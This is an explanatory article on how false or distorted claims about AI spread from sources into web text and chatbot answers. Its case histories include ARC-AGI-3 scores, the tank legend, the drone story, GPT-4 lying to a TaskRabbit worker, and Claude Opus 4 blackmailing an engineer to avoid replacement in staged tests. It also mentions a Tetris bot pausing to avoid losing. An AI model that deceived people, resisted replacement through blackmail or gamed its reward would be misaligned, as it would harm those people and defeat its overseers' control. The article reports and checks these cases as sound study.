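# How errors about AI and AI risk spread through web text and language models

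## What counts as an error about AI, and how web text becomes a model's answer

Errors about artificial intelligence (AI) are false, distorted or outdated claims about what AI systems have done, what they can do and how dangerous they are. They appear in news stories, research papers, company announcements and forum posts. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from that text and draw on it when they answer questions. People then publish some of the answers on new web pages, so the same error can go through this cycle more than once. Many readers now first encounter these errors in a chatbot's answer. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) cites a survey in which at least 46% of Americans reported using AI tools to look for information.

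Few researchers have studied errors about AI specifically. Most of the evidence on how errors spread comes from medicine, psychology and general knowledge, and applying it to errors about AI requires an argument in each case.

### Errors, distortions and outdated claims

Shao defines misinformation as any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the speaker's intent. Leaving intent out makes the definition usable for chatbots as well as for people. But "best available evidence" is a hard standard to apply to AI, because experts read the same evidence in opposite ways. A narrower definition, which is easier to apply, counts a claim about AI's history, abilities or risks as an error when its own source or the public record contradicts it. For example, if an article credits one company with a test that another company ran, anyone can find the error by checking the test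 report.

A distorted narrative is harder to catch because each of its parts may be true. It misleads by leaving out a condition, a denominator, or the fact that the event took place in a test. An outdated claim was true when its author wrote it but is false now.

Forecasts differ from all of these. If one researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 50%, they disagree, but no record exists yet that could show either to be wrong. Misquoting either estimate, though, would be an error.

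One test of AI systems, ARC-AGI-3, has produced examples of most of this within nine months. It consists of small puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the test, reported that humans could solve every game and that frontier systems (the most capable of the day) scored below 1% "as of March 2026".

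That did not last. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score rose from 0.51% at launch to 7.78% in July, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On 3 September, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the newer model scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard setup.

The launch paper's sentence is still true because it gives a date. The undated claim "AI systems score below 1% on ARC-AGI-3" was also true in March but is now false by a wide margin. An article from the spring that made this claim in the present tense is now out of date, even though its text hasn't changed.

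The same test shows how a true number can mislead. On the day ARC Prize published the 62.7%, it also published a score of 99.9% for the same model, obtained with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The other harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. A headline that gives only the 99.9% omits that the score was obtained with the non-standard harness.

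An article also makes an error if it quotes only a low score as the measure of what a model can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the harness retained its reasoning and compressed its history. Zeng and colleagues reached 99% in the summer with their own harness, but they ran it on the public set of games, used a second model to rerun any game that scored under 80, and kept the better result. An article can use any of these figures if it also describes the setup.

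The human and AI percentages also measure different things. The human "100%" is the share of games that people were able to solve. The AI score measures efficiency. A system gets 100% only if it completes every level in about as few moves as the human baseline, and it loses points for wasted moves. A reader who sees "humans 100%, AI under 1%" will probably misread the AI score as meaning that the systems solved fewer than one game in a hundred.

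People both underestimate and overestimate AI. *Six misconceptions about large language models*, by the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026), covers both kinds of mistake. Those that underestimate the systems include the beliefs that a model is "just autocomplete", the average of the internet, or a copy of its training data. Two of the six entries each cover a pair of opposite beliefs, one pair being that a chatbot remembers everything users tell it or nothing, and the other that models think like humans or understand nothing.

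Lin acknowledges that each belief contains some truth. For instance, developers do train models to predict the next piece of text. The mistake is to treat that training objective as a full description of a finished product, which may also search the web, run programs and act on the results. The opposite mistake is to take fluent prose as evidence of beliefs and desires.

Several of the slogans began as careful arguments. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad critique of the scale of language models, the origin of their data and the harms of synthetic text. The claim that models stitch words together without reference to meaning was one part of that critique. The phrase became what Lin calls a folk theory when people repeated it without this context as a general verdict. It fits the definition of a distorted narrative fairly well, because the wording was kept but applied beyond its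 original scope. Lin finds similar overreach in official documents. The publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science both state in their policies that language models are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this treats such thinking as all or nothing, when one could ask which task is at issue and how reliably a given system performs it.

Lin argues for the classification but does not count how many people hold each belief, so the list cannot settle which direction is more common. Some of its entries are also partly philosophical. A philosopher who thinks that understanding requires a body has not contradicted any record, but someone who infers from this that models cannot solve a certain kind of problem contradicts the record if a published test has already shown them solving it.

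### From a source to an answer

Suppose the sentence about scores below 1% gets from the launch paper into a chatbot's reply. In the paper, the claim has a date. A journalist short of space keeps the striking number but cuts "as of March 2026", which leaves the claim undated. Other sites quote the article, and it stays online in the present tense after the September scores come out.

Next, a crawler copies the article. Crawlers are programs that follow links and store the pages they reach, and the non-profit Common Crawl publishes the best-known archive of these pages. An archived copy keeps the wording from the day it was made, so it doesn't include any correction the newspaper makes later. Developers then run the archive through a quality filter, a rule or classifier that selects documents for training. Filters mostly score the form of a text, so a well-written news article with an outdated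 number has a good chance of passing.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers adjust the model's weights, its billions of numerical settings, until it predicts each next word or word fragment of the selected text as well as it can. Lin stresses that the result is an approximation of the patterns of language rather than a table of ready-made sentences. Training on the article slightly raises the probability that the model will produce "below 1%" after a mention of ARC-AGI-3, and training on a hundred similar articles raises it more. The weights are then frozen, and the model's knowledge ends near a cutoff date that researchers can estimate from its answers.

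In post-training, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant using example answers and human ratings of its replies. This changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. Many people instead picture post-training as a removable safety filter on top of a neutral core, which is another of Lin's six misconceptions. Post-training can teach a model to reject a famous myth, but it probably does little to correct an error about a specific, old benchmark score unless someone included it in the training.

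Many products add retrieval: when a user asks a question, software fetches web pages and gives their text to the model with the question. This can correct the answer if the software fetches ARC Prize's September page, or introduce an error if it fetches the old article. Shao describes an error of this kind from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears with search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers. Retrieval also complicates the common claim that a model knows nothing after a certain year. SAGE warns authors that this may be true of some models, and Lin replies that it is true of the weights; whether it is true of a product depends on whether the product searches the web.

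The model produces its answer one word fragment at a time, choosing each according to learned probabilities, so the same question can produce a different answer on another try. The answer is fluent, but often doesn't show how old its numbers are. If a blogger pastes it into a new web page and the next crawl collects that page, the claim appears in one more text in the crawled data. Shao raises the possibility of a feedback loop in which AI-generated inaccuracies pollute later training data, but does not measure one.

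The damage in this example happened at the retelling. Every later stage did what its designers built it to do.

### Copied errors and invented errors

The process described above ends in a copied error, a false answer that a model gives because its training text, or a page it retrieved, contains the falsehood. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because such answers are likely in its training text. They wrote 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people.

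Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family. That fits copying, since a model that imitates web text better should also reproduce more of its mistakes. Large models might instead have been confused by oddly worded questions, so Hilton, Evans and their co-author tested ordinary trivia questions with matching syntax, and the larger models did better on those. The percentages describe the models of 2021, on questions that the three had partly selected because GPT-3 failed them. The work was not about AI in particular, but the concept also applies to errors about AI, because it depends only on a falsehood being common in the text.

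Models also produce errors that no web page contains. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Their central result is that a base model, one that has only been pretrained, will make errors of this sort even if every sentence in its training data is true.

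The proof turns writing into a yes-or-no question. Imagine a test that mixes true statements from the training text, half of the total, with plausible false ones, and asks which are valid. Any language model can take this test: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues then show that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

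where |V| is the number of valid statements. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and only one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration: how far the total probability that the model gives to the statements it counts as valid differs from their actual share of the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions simply by rescaling its probabilities. What remains says that a model which cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must also write false ones.

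If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a naturalist's sightings are of species that appear in the notebook only once, then roughly a fifth of the next sightings will be of species that are not in it yet. In the same way, the number of facts that appear once can be used to estimate how many facts the model never saw and can only guess. The argument doesn't assume that the model forgets facts it saw only once.

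The 20% is approximate because the theorem also subtracts 2/364 for birthdays, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for a training set of N examples, and δ. If δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% with a hundred million examples and about 8% with one million.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The training data contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect real data, which do, to make matters worse.
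- The facts are arbitrary. Each correct answer is random and independent of the others, so no pattern lets the model work out a birthday from anything else it knows.
- There is one way to write each fact, as with a date in a fixed format.
- The questions come up as often in use as they do in training.
- The model is calibrated, so that δ is small.

The theorem depends mostly on the last condition. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never err, but it would be a poor predictor of text in which people state dates. Post-training can move a model away from calibration, so Kalai and colleagues hold that such errors are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample to any stronger claim is a question-and-answer database with a calculator attached, which answers "I don't know" to all other questions. Shao goes further than the theorem does by calling hallucinations "structurally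 inevitable" without limiting the claim to base models.

Invented answers persist in finished products, on their account, partly because of how developers grade them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or an "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose instead that a test announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1−t) points for each mistake. (For a threshold of 75% their text gives the penalty as 2. The formula gives 3, and anyone who quotes the passage without doing the sum will copy the slip.)

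Their paper covers copied errors in only a short paragraph, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", and notes that post-training reduces some of them, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Copied and invented errors need different remedies. A copied error comes from a page that somebody could correct or leave out of the training data. Deleting pages does not fix an invented error, so the remedy is more text that states the true fact, or a model that answers "I don't know".

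Models are likely to copy errors about AI from famous stories retold on hundreds of sites, and to invent details of the field's history that few people write about. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots without web search for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, a small fact from the history of machine learning, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title and year, all wrong. Such disagreement suggests that a model is guessing, since answers copied from a common source should agree. But consistent answers don't rule out guessing, because a model can also settle on one wrong guess and repeat it.

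## Case histories: four stories about AI that changed in retelling

The sentence about ARC-AGI-3 scores became false just by losing its date. Stories about AI have more details that can be lost in retelling. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, note that researchers rarely document surprising AI behaviour formally and mostly pass it on as cautionary tales or amusing anecdotes. Four such stories are documented well enough to compare their versions. All four are about AI, so they are direct evidence of how errors about AI spread.

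### The neural network that learned the weather

In the usual version, the US Army wanted to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. Researchers trained a neural network, a program that adjusts its internal settings until it sorts a set of examples correctly. The network also correctly sorted the photographs they had held back as a test, but it did no better than chance on new ones. Someone then noticed that all the pictures with tanks came from cloudy days and all the pictures without tanks from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

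The writer Gwern and several others looked for a report of this experiment for more than five years and found none. Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects about two dozen versions of the story. The oldest printed one is in a 1992 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who introduced it as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications". (Connectionism is an older name for research on neural networks.) Hubert Dreyfus published the story again that year in a book, in almost the same words but without "the legend of", so the passage reads as history. Jeff Kaufman points out this omission in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). Neither the article nor the book cites a source.

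Later versions of the story kept the ending and changed nearly everything else. Neil Fraser's 1998 version put the tanks in the cloudy photographs, though they had been in the sunny ones in 1992. A 2002 lecture at Rice University set the story in the 1991 Gulf War, with unmanned tanks firing wildly on overcast days. In 2006, N. Katherine Hayles replaced the empty woods with plywood tanks. In Blay Whitby's 2012 textbook, the network relied on the angle of the shadows, because the army used the range in the morning and the photographer went back after lunch. In 2017, Tomaso Poggio of MIT told the *New York Times* a version in which the network distinguished American tanks from Russian ones.

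Several of these people doubted the story while they told it. Whitby called it an urban myth, and Fraser wrote that it "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter".

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told a different version as fact in 2011. In his account, the pictures came from two rolls of film, one of which had come out slightly darker in development, and the researchers noticed the difference within hours. Minsky knew the early work on perceptrons, the simple neural networks of the 1960s, so his account carries some weight, but he named no laboratory, person or year. Just before, he had told a similar story about a perceptron that separated Bach chorales from student exercises. He gave more detail in that one, saying that the machine belonged to a friend in Italy and that he had spotted the flaw himself.

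The story most likely began with a remark at a conference. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin emailed Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer who had retold the story as a parable, to say that it came from him. He wrote that about half a century earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, a speaker had described a network that could detect tanks in a picture. He recalled standing up and saying that the picture with the tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy one, so the network had only learned to tell bright from dim, but he did not mention anyone checking this.

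Gwern connects the talk to a 1962–63 project at Philco-Ford, in which Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall built a classifier to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it worked so well that the Army made the final reports secret. A 1962 technical report describes a processing step that removes overall brightness, so this system would have had trouble sorting photographs by weather. In Gwern's reconstruction, nobody in the room could answer Fredkin, someone in the audience repeated the possible flaw as an actual one, and secrecy kept Kanal and Randall from publishing results that would have contradicted it. People retelling the story then made up the missing parts, such as how the researchers discovered the flaw.

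This is plausible but partly guesswork. Fredkin was recalling an event from fifty years earlier and did not name the speaker. Secrecy could also have hidden a real failure. Gwern's firmer findings are that the versions contradict each other on almost every detail, and that any citations lead back only to recent texts such as Dreyfus's. Other legends about early AI can be traced to a document. According to one, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop expected a single graduate student to solve computer vision in a summer. In their 1955 proposal, they asked for ten people for two months and hoped for a significant advance on one or more problems.

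Classifiers can make the mistake described in the tank story, whether or not the story is true. Thomas Dietterich's group trained a classifier on photographs of 54 classes of insects. Student workers had photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture that influence the output, showed that it was relying on the bubbles rather than the insects. Dietterich was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)".

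Gwern accepts that such cases happen but thinks the tank story exaggerates how badly they usually turn out. In a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, one car classifier's accuracy fell from 57% to 36% when they moved it to a different image collection, a large but not total loss. Gwern also fears that the story makes neural networks look like toys. If it does, the error plays down AI, even though people tell the story as a warning.

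A similar story about wolves does have a source. In 2017 Evgeniy Nikolaychuk wrote, as an example of a machine learning the wrong thing, that a network meant to tell dogs from wolves had learned to detect snow, because the wolves in its pictures stood on snow and the dogs on grass. The network came from a 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues who, as Gwern notes, had "trained this bad classifier intentionally". They wanted to find out whether people would notice the flaw when shown what the classifier relied on, using a new method called LIME. Almost all the participants did, and they trusted the classifier much less afterwards. The network did learn to detect snow, but Nikolaychuk left out that the researchers had intended this.

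### The drone that killed its operator

In late May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* quotes him as saying "We were training it in simulation" to find and destroy surface-to-air missiles. He said the drone got points for each missile it destroyed, but a human operator sometimes told it to hold back. "So, what did it do? It killed the operator." According to Hamilton, the trainers then took away points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

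The society included the story in a conference report on its website, and it went viral from there. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) quotes a tweet shared hundreds of times. The tweet began with "The Air Force trained an AI drone" and did not mention a simulation, although an attached screenshot did.

On 2 June the society added a notice to its page. Hamilton now said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to, since this was "a plausible outcome". An Air Force spokesperson told Full Fact that the service had conducted no such simulation and that people appeared to have taken Hamilton's comments out of context.

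The press did not introduce the central mistake here. Hamilton himself said "in simulation", so a reporter who wrote that a colonel had described a simulation quoted him correctly. The "out of context" explanation fits his recorded words badly. When DefenseScoop asked later, the Air Force again put the trouble down to "inaccurate reporting". Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, called the thought experiment an example of the Defense Department taking safety seriously, although Hamilton had said that it came from outside the military. (Horowitz may have meant only that Hamilton was thinking about such risks.)

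Full Fact does not treat the denial as conclusive, because it could not check every simulation that the Air Force or its partners may have run, and nobody has said where the thought experiment came from. But the only source for the event withdrew the claim within days, and there is no other evidence that it happened.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told DefenseScoop that several corrections came out quickly but that the damage was done. People who already distrusted the military with AI responded that it could have happened anyway. Explaining why a correction can fail like this would take experiments on readers.

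Hamilton's reasoning has some support. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security pointed out that systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect points, often collect them in ways their designers did not intend. He thinks this usually happens because the program takes its directions literally, not because it understands its situation and turns on its controller. His example was a reinforcement learning bot that paused Tetris just before it would have lost. That example also seems to have changed slightly in retelling. Gwern attributes what looks like the same case to a 2013 program that ranked states of the game's memory, a method few specialists would call reinforcement learning.

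### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA worker

CAPTCHAs are puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) described in a few bullet points how GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, to get help with one. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

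The example came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that had tested whether an early version of GPT-4 could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The same passage of OpenAI's report gives ARC's overall finding that GPT-4 was "ineffective" at all three.

ARC's evaluation team, now the organisation METR, published its own account on 17 March as *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023). According to *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, a blog post that checks retellings of the test against ARC's documents, the visible text of ARC's report on the case describes the model navigating to the TaskRabbit website and choosing a worker. A note that appears only when the cursor hovers over the text explains that ARC had no good browsing tool, so a researcher carried out the model's commands by hand.

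The fullest record is *The TaskRabbit example*, a six-page account that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote after the excerpt drew more attention than it expected. During the test, ARC let researchers help the model past obstacles that seemed trivial, because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond the model's reach. The prompt stated that the model could not solve CAPTCHAs. The model's task was to hire a human to open an account for it with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. ARC supplied a TaskRabbit login, the false name Mary Brown and a debit card with $250 on it.

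The model wrote the job description, offered $20, picked a worker and sent the messages. About 15 minutes after the chat began, the worker had opened the account, which completed the task. By then, the model's only lie had been the name that ARC had given it.

Logging in to the new account brought up another CAPTCHA. The model wrote that it could delegate this one to another instance of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. A researcher replaced that line with a reminder that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model went back to the worker, who solved the puzzle from a screenshot, and the site then showed a second one. At that point the worker asked whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, neither of which a human had suggested. It then sent the worker the excuse about its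 eyesight.

The worker solved the second puzzle too. The model left a five-star review and a 10% tip before going back to enter the answer, and by then the CAPTCHA had timed out. The researcher did not want to trouble the worker again and stopped there.

Retellings from outside ARC erred in both directions. Examples come from Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be 'Vision-Impaired' Human*, Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Can Lie on TaskRabbit*, stories in Stealth Optional and Futurism, and a reader's comment in the Boing Boing forum thread *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around Captcha*.

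| Retelling | ARC's record |
|---|---|
| Vice: GPT-4 hired the worker by claiming to be a person with impaired vision | The worker had already finished the first job when the model made this claim |
| Stealth Optional: the software was "let loose" to make free decisions and simply hired a human | The prompt told the model to hire a human |
| Gizmodo: the model posed as a blind worker and got a CAPTCHA code by text message | The model posed as the customer and got the answers in the site's chat |
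| Futurism: the prompt told the model to hide that it was a robot | The model wrote that line itself |
| Boing Boing comment: probably nobody hired a real person | A real person did the work; a researcher stood in for the browsing tool |

Vice did say that some details were unclear, and it reported the "ineffective" finding near the end. In OpenAI's bullet points, the model reasons out loud when prompted to, and Futurism's writer apparently made the understandable mistake of taking that reasoning for the prompt.

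*Modern-day Ghost Stories* also quotes Gary Rivlin's book *AI Valley*, which says that the model hired a human to solve CAPTCHAs "and then lied about it" but doesn't mention the researcher. *TIME* did report that researchers had to give GPT-4 a hint. The blog post includes conversations with three chatbots about what they think of the coverage, so chatbots' opinions about this story are now on the web as well.

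A second post on the same blog, *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, argues that the researcher "moved the goal post" by pushing the model to continue after it had completed its task. That is a fair reading of the sequence, but the model still wrote the lie without help, and ARC's own document discloses every intervention.

The test is also listed in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of AI harms, as *Incident 498*. The entry lists OpenAI and the TaskRabbit worker as the harmed parties, and OpenAI and "GPT-4 researchers" as the deployers of the system. It cites two sources, a *Telegraph* article and OpenAI's report, and classifies the case under fraud and scams. According to the entry, researchers reported the behaviour, and a machine-assigned label places it before deployment. But the entry does not name ARC or mention the help, and anyone who counts the database's entries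 as real-world incidents will include this test. Dharna and colleagues left most staged tests out of their collection because they wanted behaviour that surprised researchers who were working on something else.

The record supports the claim that an early GPT-4, with no instruction to deceive, wrote a false statement to a real person who had asked it a direct question. Because this is a single transcript, no one can use it to estimate how often the model would do this.

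### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test

Anthropic launched its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a 120-page safety report. In one group of tests, Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair.

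Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Anthropic reported that the model otherwise strongly preferred ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. When the emails in the scenario said that the new system was more capable but shared the model's values, the model still chose blackmail in 84% of runs. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values, but Anthropic didn't give that figure.

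Some early reports said the scenario was fictional. Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived", and Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) mentioned the fictional emails. The Decoder's headline, "Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced", left this out, though the article mentions simulated threats. IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* turned the one invented engineer into "engineers who tried to deactivate it".

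The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* also gave the figure "84% of rollouts" without the scenario that produced it. A rollout is one run of a test, but a reader who does not know the term could conclude that the model blackmails people in five out of six conversations.

Notebookcheck kept the point that such acts are rare in ordinary use, but it linked two unrelated findings. It wrote that the blackmail rate underscores why Anthropic released the model under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections than for any earlier model. According to Axios, that level largely concerns the model's ability to help someone produce nuclear and biological weapons.

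Within a week, Goldman (2025) complained in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* that such headlines frightened people without helping them. She also worried that the backlash would lead other companies to publish less.

Later that year Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several developers. Anthropic opened it by saying that everything in it had happened in simulations and that no real people were involved. This statement is the closest thing to a correction in this case, although Anthropic had made no mistake to correct. Anthropic's own account also changed slightly, from an engineer having the affair in the launch report to an executive in the later study's summary of the same experiment. Both descriptions may be accurate for some version, because the launch report covers a group of scenarios.

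People often confuse the 84% with the 96% from the later study. An article that says blackmail "rose from 84% to 96%" compares two different tests. For the 96%, Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4 to serve American interests, then told it that the company was changing direction and would replace it that day with a system that had the opposite agenda. The rate was 86% when Anthropic dropped the assigned goal and said that the new system had the same goals as the old one, and this is the condition that resembles the launch test. Each rate in the study comes from 100 runs, so the 86% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, and there is no reason to think that it differs from 84%.

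None of these numbers estimates how often the model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and they ruled out alternatives to misbehaving one at a time. For example, they implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the board could not be reached. They also acknowledge that putting so many important facts together may have made the models more likely to use all of them.

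But Anthropic did not tell the model to blackmail anyone in any prompt, and it would be just as wrong to say that it did. When the researchers removed both the threat and the goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. When they told Opus 4 directly not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%.

The results also don't support the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious test. In 500 further runs, the researchers told it to work out first whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in an evaluation. Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour, so this evidence is suggestive at best. The tests also cannot show whether web text about rogue AI caused the behaviour. Testing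 that requires training experiments.

In 2025 Anthropic knew of no case of this kind outside tests. That sentence, too, needs its date.

### Kinds of change, and what cases cannot show

The changes in these stories fall into a few kinds, and one retelling often combines several:

- A possibility becomes an event. For the tanks this probably took decades, and Hamilton did it within a single talk.
- A deliberate set-up disappears, as with the wolf classifier and the blackmail headlines.
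- Something that people did becomes something the model did, or the reverse. Stealth Optional and Futurism made these opposite mistakes about the same test.
- A number loses the condition it belongs to.
- Two true statements merge into a false one, as when Vice made the lie the means of hiring the worker.
- Tellers add details that no earlier version had, such as the plywood tanks or the text message.

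Not all of these retellings are errors in the strict sense. Gizmodo's blind worker is an error, because ARC's transcript contradicts it. The headlines about blackmail are distorted narratives, since the model did write the threats. The tank story fits neither category well. No record of the experiment exists, so only other versions of the story contradict it.

Case histories can show where a story changed and sometimes who changed it, but not how common such changes are. These four became cases because something went wrong, and hardly anyone writes up a story that reporters passed on correctly. The choice of retellings within each case has the same problem, because a sentence about a blind worker is easier to notice than an accurate paragraph. More of the examples here exaggerate AI's danger or independence than play it down, but that could also come from the selection. To estimate a rate,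 researchers would have to sample articles or citations first and then check each one against its source.

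## Case history: a survey figure on human extinction

Survey results also change as people retell them. In the spring of 2023, a claim spread that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct from failing to control AI. The claim comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group published its questions and data, so anyone can compare the retellings with the original.

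### The 2022 survey

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, a response rate of 17%. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts asked each person a random selection of the questions.

Three of the questions mentioned extinction. For the outcomes question, respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for the worst outcome was 5%. Of those who answered, 48% gave it at least 10%, and 25% gave it zero.

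AI Impacts added two questions that year to find out how bad an outcome respondents meant by "extremely bad". It asked one random group how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 149 answers had a median of 5%. It asked another group how likely the same outcome was from a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 162 answers had a median of 10%, and exactly half of them, 81, were 10% or higher.

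These two medians are in the wrong order. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from losing control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. AI Impacts suggests that this was either chance, since different people answered each question, or people's known tendency to find a specific story more probable than a vague one. The gap is also smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers. When about half of a group says 10% or more, a few answers can move the median from 5% to 10%.

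### From respondents to researchers

Tristan Harris made the figure famous in a talk with Aza Raskin. The web page for the podcast version, the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), says half of AI researchers believe there is "a 10% or greater chance that humans will go extinct" because they cannot control AI. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, Harris gives the figure twice in a row for emphasis.

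Harris gave the right number for the control question, but he attributed it to "AI researchers" rather than to the 162 respondents, and he mentioned only extinction, leaving out the disempowerment of humanity. That omission began with the first summary of the results, in which Katja Grace (2022), who led the survey, used "x-risk" for one question and "human extinction" for the other, although both had asked about extinction or disempowerment.

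A month later the physicist Max Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, left out the loss of control as well. He wrote that half of AI researchers put the chance of AI "causing human extinction" at 10% or more. This combines the result of the control question with the wording of the general one. The inference is logically valid, because anyone who sees a 10% chance of extinction from uncontrolled AI should see at least that much from AI of any kind. But AI Impacts had asked the general question too, and the median answer was 5%. (Tegmark may instead have rounded up the 48% from the outcomes question.) Futurism quoted his sentence. TIME last updated the article in August 2026, and it still describes the 2022 survey as "recent".

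Other versions went further. In the *New York Times*, Yuval Noah Harari, Harris and Raskin attributed the answer to "over 700 top academics", roughly the number of people who took any part of the survey. Harris also posted a picture of a crashed plane on Twitter with the words "50% thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES". NBC's Lester Holt gave one of the more careful versions. According to the transcript in *Video Link*, he told viewers that "nearly half said they believe" the chance was at least 10%, which fits the outcomes question.

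### "A response rate of 4 percent"

In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt called the claim false and asked the *New York Times* and TIME to correct it. She objected that the questions gave no time frame and that AI Impacts took money from organisations that already worried about AI. She also thought it "quite a stretch" to treat 81 people as half of a field with hundreds of thousands of members.

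That last objection is weaker than it sounds, because a random sample of 162 people has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and this hardly depends on the size of the field. The figure's reliability depends more on whether the people who answered think like the people who didn't, and in 2022 nobody knew. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had worked on the data analysis, wrote in *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) that he didn't think the team had data on selection bias. In addition, 27% of those who started the survey did not finish it. If all of them would have answered below 10%, the share answering 10% or more would fall from half to about 37%.

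Mathias Sundin (2023), in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, made an error in the opposite direction. He divided the 162 answers by the 4,271 people AI Impacts had contacted and got "a response rate of 4 percent". But most people who took the survey never saw the control question, because AI Impacts had randomly given them other questions. Both this figure and Sundin's second one, 22% of the 738, wrongly count those people as having failed to answer.

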